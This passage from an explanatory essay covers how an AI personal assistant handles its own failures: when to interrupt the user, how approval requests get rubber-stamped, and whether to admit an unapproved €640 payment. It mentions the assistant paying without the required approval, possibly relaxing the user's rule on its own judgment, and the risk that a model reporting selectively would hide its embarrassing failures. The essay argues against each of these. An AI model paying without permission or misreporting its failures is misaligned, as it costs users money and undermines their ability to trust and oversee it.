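The assistant should therefore interrupt her only for some failures, including any that cost money, reached another person, destroyed something or broke an explicit rule, and any whose effects she could still reverse. It should tell her about a broken rule even if no harm followed, because the failure changes how far she can trust it with her other rules. Minor errors, such as a wrongly capitalised calendar entry, can go into a weekly list that she reads if she likes.

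The product, rather than the model, should apply these criteria, and she should be able to tighten them. If the model selected which of its failures warranted a message, the embarrassing ones might end up in the weekly list. The message can also be shorter than the replies in the table, with the payment and amount in the first line and the log entries one tap away.

Approval requests have a similar problem because users may approve them reflexively, as Meta's executives mentioned to Axios at Muse's launch. Suppose an assistant makes 100 payments a month, two of them wrong. If the user has to approve all 100, she might read 20 per cent of the requests properly and catch an average of 0.4 wrong payments a month. If the assistant asks only about new payees, non-refundable purchases and sums above 50 euros, she might get eight requests and read 90 per cent of them properly. She would then catch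 an average of 1.8 wrong payments a month, provided that both were among the eight.

She would catch none of the wrong payments if they were small and went to familiar payees, but a daily limit on total spending would keep that loss small. KIberblick gives a similar example from the Model Spec, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. Such a change is unusual and could be expensive, so she is more likely to pay attention to the request.

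However, the user in the Lisbon story told the assistant to ask before paying for anything, and it can't relax that rule just because it has concluded that she isn't reading the requests. It can propose a narrower rule once, when it isn't trying to buy something, and she has to accept it explicitly. The days after a breach are a bad time to propose it, because the assistant would be asking for more freedom just after misusing what it had.

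More detailed approval requests would also help. "Approve €640 to the airline?" gives her no way to spot the misread date. She would probably have noticed it if the request had said "Wednesday 6 May, a month before the conference in your calendar."

### Admissions and liability

Admitting "I paid €640 without your approval" adds very little to what the user's bank statement and the log already show, although a provider's lawyers may object that an admission could help her if she sues. The assistant should leave out guesses about blame, such as "the company's software is defective", because it doesn't know whether they are true. Such guesses also carry more legal risk than the admission does.

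Under England's Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. Other countries have different rules, so a provider could have its lawyers agree on standard wording in advance. If a lawyer had to read each message before it was sent, the user might lose her chance to cancel the flight.

Disclosure will still cost the provider money, because some users who learn of an unapproved payment will claim refunds they wouldn't otherwise have claimed. But the assistant spent that money without permission, so anything the provider saves by keeping quiet comes at its users' expense. If users find out later, the provider will have to explain why it didn't tell them, as well as why the assistant made the payment.
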